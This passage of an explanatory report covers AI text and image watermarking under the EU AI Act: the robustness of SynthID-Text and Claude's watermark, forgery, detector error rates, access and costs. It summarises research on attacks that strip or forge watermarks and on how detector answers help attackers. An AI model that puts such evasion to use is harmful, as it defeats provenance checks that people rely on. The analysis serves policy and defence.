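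Paraphrase and translation do more damage because they change most of the words, so some researchers try to tie the mark to the meaning of a passage instead. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tested such schemes at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At its stronger setting, the paper's own scheme detected 99.9 percent of unedited texts at 200 tokens, but 54 percent after paraphrase, 52 percent after translation into German and 30 percent after translation into French. The translation results were the best in the comparison. A competing scheme detected 65 percent after paraphrase but needed much more computation.

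Accepting a false-positive rate of 5 percent raised the German result to 90 percent and the French one to 75 percent, but with five times as many false alarms.

*TTMark* (2026) strengthens SynthID-Text by adding a signal carried by pairs of tokens. After a model rephrased 30 percent of each passage, this raised the true-positive rate by 13 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, with about the same text quality. *SAMark* (2026) reports that its watermark survives extreme paraphrasing that leaves most competing schemes with no detectable signal. Each paper's results favour its own scheme, but both report that older schemes lose much of their signal.

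Determined attackers are even more successful. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) cites earlier research in which one attack evaded detection more than 96 percent of the time. Another attack, based on translation, lowered the probability that a detector scores a marked text higher than an unmarked one from 0.95 to 0.67, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

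A text watermark is also a poor way to store a message, such as the name of the model. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) hid 32 bits in passages with little effect on the wording. After edits to 10 percent of the words, the detector almost never recovered the whole message, and after a paraphrase it read each bit little better than chance. For now, a text detector can realistically show only whether a particular company's watermark is present.

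### Forged text marks

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that an outsider could strip watermarks from AI text and forge them on human writing. The attacks worked on schemes that experts had considered secure. They succeeded more than 80 percent of the time and cost less than $50, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*. The experiment predates Claude's watermark by two years, so it doesn't establish that anyone can forge that one. Whether someone can may depend on details that Anthropic has not published.

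Outsiders can also find out that a model uses SynthID-Text. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports a test that detects the scheme from the model's answers alone. Detecting the watermark falls far short of being able to copy it, but it means a company can't rely on nobody noticing it.

A journalist whose own flood report carried a forged watermark would be in a weaker position than the photographer, who might have a signed original file, because text pasted into a web page has no signature.

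### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced on 11 August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text, and three days later said the method was a version of SynthID-Text. The company has not said how many layers its version uses. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to one region.

Anthropic has since added text watermarks to older models. In early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the output is. This fits how the watermark works, since settings that leave the sampler less choice also leave less room for a mark.

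A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved in producing the text, but not that Claude was the author. If someone writes a report in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full mark even though the facts and argument are the person's own. A negative result shows even less, because a person or another company's model may have written the text, or someone may have rewritten what Claude produced. Blopig also raises the possibility that a model trained on large amounts of Claude's writing could pick up a faint trace of the watermark, though this has not been measured.

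Critics objected that Claude marks more text than the law requires. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, complained that it marks text the model has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed to press releases that people draft and Claude then tidies up or translates. Anthropic replied that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for a detector to find the watermark. This answers the complaint about proofreading but not the one about translations, which the Commission also exempts and Claude marks in full.

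A detector now exists, but only as a private preview for some business customers and for eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Anthropic gives no true-positive or false-positive rates for it on its help page. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported that in late November most people still couldn't test a text themselves. On the day the duty began to apply to older systems, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

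Google has used SynthID-Text in the Gemini app and website since 2024, though independent tests at the time found no sign of it in text from the programming interface (API). In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let API developers opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). OpenAI's own tests showed that editing can weaken the mark, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no 'silver bullet'* reports that xAI was the only major developer of language models not to sign the Code. The Act still applies to xAI. Since each company holds its own key, someone checking the flood report has to query each detector separately.

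### Whether watermarks make the writing worse

The technology writer John Gruber called Claude's watermark a perversion of writing. He argued that no tool should "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to embed hidden clues about a text's origin (quoted in Keyvan, 2026, *AI text watermarking and quality loss*).

The best evidence for the experts who reject such complaints is Google's live test, in which Gemini gave some users watermarked answers and others unmarked ones. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports that its internal tests also found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

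Theory supports these results for one version of SynthID-Text, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. The sampler still picks "stranded" as often as before, and only the source of the randomness differs. Gruber's objection therefore has little force against a single answer, because the watermark doesn't make a worse word more likely. But another version gives up some variety for a stronger signal, and Blopig notes that Anthropic has not said which settings it uses. Even the first version can reduce variety within a long response. Most readers would never notice, but it could matter to a scientist who generates and compares thousands of candidate sequences.

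Thumbs ratings would also miss some changes in behaviour. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* that researchers had found watermarking could make a model less secure by changing how consistently it follows its safety rules. Users rating ordinary answers would be unlikely to notice that change.

The quality complaint would be stronger if regulators demanded much more robust marks. An older method, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, uses the key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half and makes every green token more likely. Increasing that likelihood further makes the mark easier to detect, but it also makes the model produce words it otherwise wouldn't.

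## Detectors, costs and the industry's claims about maturity

A company that keeps its text watermark weak to preserve the quality of the writing has to rely more on its detector. Some detectors look for a mark that a company added, such as a watermark or a signed note. Others, which the Code calls forensic detectors, look for traces that AI leaves by accident, such as a style typical of AI text or unusual noise in a picture. Forensic detectors can examine content that nobody marked, but their results are guesses.

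### Guessing from style

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes two ways to build a forensic detector for text. Developers can train a classifier on many texts labelled as human or artificial, or they can use a language model to compute how probable each word in a text was. Language models tend to pick probable words, so a text made up mostly of them is more likely to be artificial. The second method works best with a model similar to the one that wrote the text, but the person checking the text usually can't tell which model that was.

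Both methods do well on curated test collections and worse on real-world text. Paraphrasing weakens them, a classifier may fail on kinds of writing missing from its training data, and developers can train an open model specifically to evade detection. Puccetti finds the same weaknesses in commercial services such as GPTZero and Pangram.

The study rates the accuracy of forensic text detectors in words rather than as a percentage, placing them one step below watermarks on a five-step scale. A single percentage would be hard to interpret because the error rate depends on the kind of text and the model that generated it. Goonatilake and Ateniese reported high detection rates for pictures, but they trained each detector on the removal method it had to detect, so those rates also need careful interpretation.

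In the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues made forensic detection optional, noting that it was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), Paul Friedl agrees that these tools are unreliable but thinks the Code dismisses them too early. When someone has stripped the marks, or used a system that never adds any, forensic detection may be the only remedy left, and large AI companies know best what traces their models leave. This is a good argument for making those companies help with the research, but a weaker one for making each detect its own unmarked output, because people who want to deceive can choose another company's model. The second draft had encouraged signatories to help develop forensic detectors for all generative models on the EU market, while the final measure covers only a signatory's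 own system or model.

### When a detector finds no mark

As with text, a missing watermark does not prove that the flooded station picture is genuine. The picture may come from a model that adds no watermark or from another company's model, or someone may have removed the watermark.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, 500 come from AI and 250 of those carry a mark. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent would leave about 767 pictures unflagged, and about 272 of these, more than a third, would come from AI. A perfect detector would reduce that number only to 250, because the remaining AI pictures never had a mark.

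Detection services should therefore report "no mark found" rather than call the content human-made. Puccetti describes a minimal interface that would return either "AI-generated" or "Human Written", and the second result would often be wrong. The final Code requires results to be clear and, where feasible, to identify the technique behind them. The second draft, by Bontcheva and colleagues, also required results to indicate the detector's level of confidence where feasible, but the final Code drops this requirement.

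### When a detector finds a mark

The reliability of a positive result depends on how common marked content is among the items checked. The table shows the results of applying the same detector to 10,000 items, then the effect of using a stricter one.

| Marked items | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 percent | 900 | 90 | 91 percent |
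| 100 | 1 percent | 90 | 99 | 48 percent |
| 100 | 0.1 percent | 90 | about 10 | 90 percent |

When only one item in a hundred carries a mark, most flags are wrong, even though the detector is as accurate as before. A fact-checker who submits only suspicious pictures can therefore trust a flag more than a platform that scans every upload can. Research on text detection usually reports the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want to flag fewer than one human text in a million.

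### A hundred detectors

Someone who finds the flood picture online usually doesn't know which company's system might have made it. According to IPTC, fact-checkers have had to upload images by hand to each provider's system. Every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If 100 detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked items, and their errors are independent, the probability that an unmarked item gets at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

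The real figure would probably be lower. Many companies build on another company's model and can share its detector, and some errors will overlap, for instance when a repetitive text triggers false positives in several detectors at once. With ten independent detectors, the combined false-positive rate falls to about 10 percent. But keeping the combined rate at 1 percent across 100 detectors would require each to have a false-positive rate of about 0.01 percent. In the earlier example of a 200-token prose passage, that threshold would reduce the share of marked texts detected from 78 percent to about 27 percent.

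Bontcheva and colleagues justify interoperability by lower costs for signatories and easier access for users. The build-up of false alarms is another reason to send each query to the right detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must implement at least one of four solutions:

- a standard access method, open to the public, through which a checking service can send queries to the relevant detectors and interpret the answers;
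- a signpost in the content that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a consortium that any signatory can join;
- another solution that works comparably well.

Only the signpost identifies the right detector by itself. A standard access method makes it easier to query every detector, which could increase the number of false alarms. A consortium could at least set its members' thresholds jointly. Puccetti proposes a central verifier that would look for valid signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to every participating provider. Puccetti expects this to show with sufficient confidence whether one of them generated the text. With many participants, however, each would need a much stricter threshold to limit false alarms.

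The second draft required the signpost for images, audio and video, as an extra watermark that anyone could read. Bontcheva and colleagues conceded that it couldn't offer security guarantees and exempted it from the requirement to resist attacks. A public mark is easier to forge than a secret one, but a forged signpost would only send the query to the wrong detector, which would look for its own secret watermark and normally not find it. Making the signpost optional therefore gave up a useful tool for images, although signatories may still use it.

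Embedding a message that identifies the right detector was never realistic for chatbot text, because a message in a text watermark barely survives light editing. People who check plain text will probably have to try several detectors, and each detector is least reliable on text.

### Who can use the detectors

Signatories must provide a way to check every type of mark they use. They can publish a specification for others to build on, release software or run an online service. Checking is normally free, but a signatory whose AI system has fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who sends a very large number of requests, if its detector is expensive to run. Signatories must let regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil-society organisations make unlimited requests for free.

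The general public must have access to the detector if it may see the content. A company can restrict access when its AI system serves a closed professional group and safeguards stop the output from spreading. It can also reserve text watermark detectors for verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, until more reliable methods become standard. Anthropic's private preview probably relies on this exception.

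Critics disagree about whether access is too narrow or too wide. Ball (2026) complains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people cannot reach the detectors and that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The Code does give the public access to image detectors, but the recipient first has to suspect the picture and look for the right service. The Code only encourages signatories to get detectors built into the platforms where people see such pictures.

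Friedl, in his Verfassungsblog essay, worries instead that wide access makes detectors easier to defeat. He argues that the Code restricts access for text but opens it for photographs, video and audio, where determined attackers have the most to gain. The removal experiments support his concern, since even yes-or-no answers from a detector helped the attacker. Bontcheva and colleagues require good cybersecurity for detection services and encourage limits on queries. But they also promise unlimited queries to every newsroom, researcher and school, so a signatory has to verify who is asking.

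The second draft required detectors to run on the user's own device or on servers in the EU. The final Code dropped this rule, so a signatory can process uploads elsewhere if it follows EU data-protection law, including the rules on transfers abroad. The signatory must delete the uploaded content as soon as the check finishes, which matters to a journalist checking a leaked document. Users can also request a signed record of the result, with a digital fingerprint of the file and the time of the check.

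### What marking and detection cost

Adding a mark costs very little. Puccetti rates the cost of signed metadata as negligible and estimates that a text watermark takes less computation than generating a single token. Anthropic says its watermark adds no tokens to an answer. Logging costs more because the provider has to store every output and search the records.

Detection can be more expensive, because some methods run the passage through the language model again. As a rough guide, Puccetti compares three providers' prices from April 2025, which averaged $2.30 per million tokens for reading text and $8 for writing it. A check of this kind would therefore cost about 29 percent as much as generating the text. At that price, checking a million 1,000-token articles would cost $2,300. If each article went to 100 detectors, the total would be $230,000, so sending each one only to the right detector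 would save money as well as prevent false alarms. A detector for SynthID-Text should be cheaper, since it uses only the key and the text.

These amounts exclude the cost of keeping the service online and secure, verifying expert users and testing the system. A replacement detector must also read the company's older marks. Such costs depend less on the number of users, so they weigh more heavily on small companies. Clifford Chance's *Making AI transparency work*, a briefing on an industry roundtable that Amazon supported, reports concerns about the computing, infrastructure and operating burdens on smaller firms. The participants wanted regular testing and monitoring to be voluntary. CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage* reports that smaller providers argued in the last round of consultation that large platforms could absorb the costs more easily.

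The roundtable briefing gives no cost figures, so it's hard to judge how serious the burden is. The Code reduces the burden by letting signatories use another company's marks and detectors and rely on that company's test results. The complaint is therefore strongest for a small company that trained its own model and has to run its own detector.

### Whether the technology is ready

Industry groups objected to the Code's technical demands from the start. CCIA Europe's *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025) reported experts' view that no single solution was both hard to remove and easy to detect across different systems. The association, which represents technology companies, asked the drafters not to prescribe technologies that might soon be obsolete. It also warned that people would stop noticing labels if every spell-checked email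 carried one. That concern is reasonable for visible labels but hardly applies to watermarks and metadata, which people don't see unless they check for them.

In July 2026, CCIA Europe and three other associations raised more specific objections in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026). They called text watermarking immature and said that combining several marks was disproportionate for low-risk content, adding costs without protecting users much better. The statement gives no figures for those costs. The objection to multiple marks is weak for free-form text, because the Code requires only a watermark there.

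The associations' best technical point is that a company building products on someone else's model can't influence how the model's software draws each token if it receives only the finished text. The Code does not oblige the model's developer to add the watermark. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer watermarked text, but a company whose supplier doesn't has no easy way to comply.

The associations also feared that regulators would treat the voluntary Code as a minimum standard for everyone. The final Guidelines, published 17 days later, partly confirmed this, since the Commission expects companies that don't sign the Code to compare their measures with it. The associations had also asked that AI translations and summaries not automatically need marks, and the Guidelines exempted translations but not summaries.

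The Commission's own evidence partly supports the claim that the technology is immature. In May it published separate studies it had commissioned on text, audio, and images and video (European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026)). In the text study, Puccetti concludes that existing methods come close to meeting each legal requirement individually but that none meets them all. A watermark that survives editing can also survive a change of meaning, so someone could insert a false statement into a chatbot's answer and make the company appear responsible. Signed metadata would reveal the change, but the forger can remove it, so combining the two marks does not solve the problem. The study still recommends having both available for most uses of AI text, so it gives little support to those who would delay marking until the methods improve.

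Civil-society groups and researchers argued in the consultation for stronger safeguards and more consistent rules across platforms, according to CADE. Friedl accepts the industry's premise and doubts that any technology will ever mark all AI content robustly. But he concludes that regulators should oblige AI companies, platforms and researchers to keep working together on detection, and should regularly revisit who gets access to which tools. This would address the Code's heavy dependence on platforms and other companies that it does not bind.

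### Who signed

Despite these objections, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers by 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes AI videos, also signed, although both had taken part in the roundtable that raised doubts about watermarking.

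The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much AI content will carry marks. The list includes Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, and companies that sell marking or detection tools can also sign. It does not include Amazon, Apple, Adobe, ByteDance, Midjourney, Stability AI or ElevenLabs, several of which offer widely used tools for making images or voices. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing, so City AM was wrong to describe xAI as the only major language-model developer not to sign. The Act still applies to any of these companies that offers generative systems in the EU.

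A company can sign the Code without considering watermarking technology mature. The European Commission promises signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork, and the Code calls for robustness only as far as it is feasible, so a company may have reason to sign even if it doubts that its text watermark will survive paraphrasing.

The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September to share good practice and improve the technology. Its page on the Code, last updated on 18 November, still described the launch as upcoming. A delay would matter most for the detectors, since signatories have until 2 February to make them work together.

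The extra time for older systems ended on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reminded providers that they could now face fines for unmarked output. No enforcement case appears to have become public in the first three days, but that is too short a time to judge compliance.
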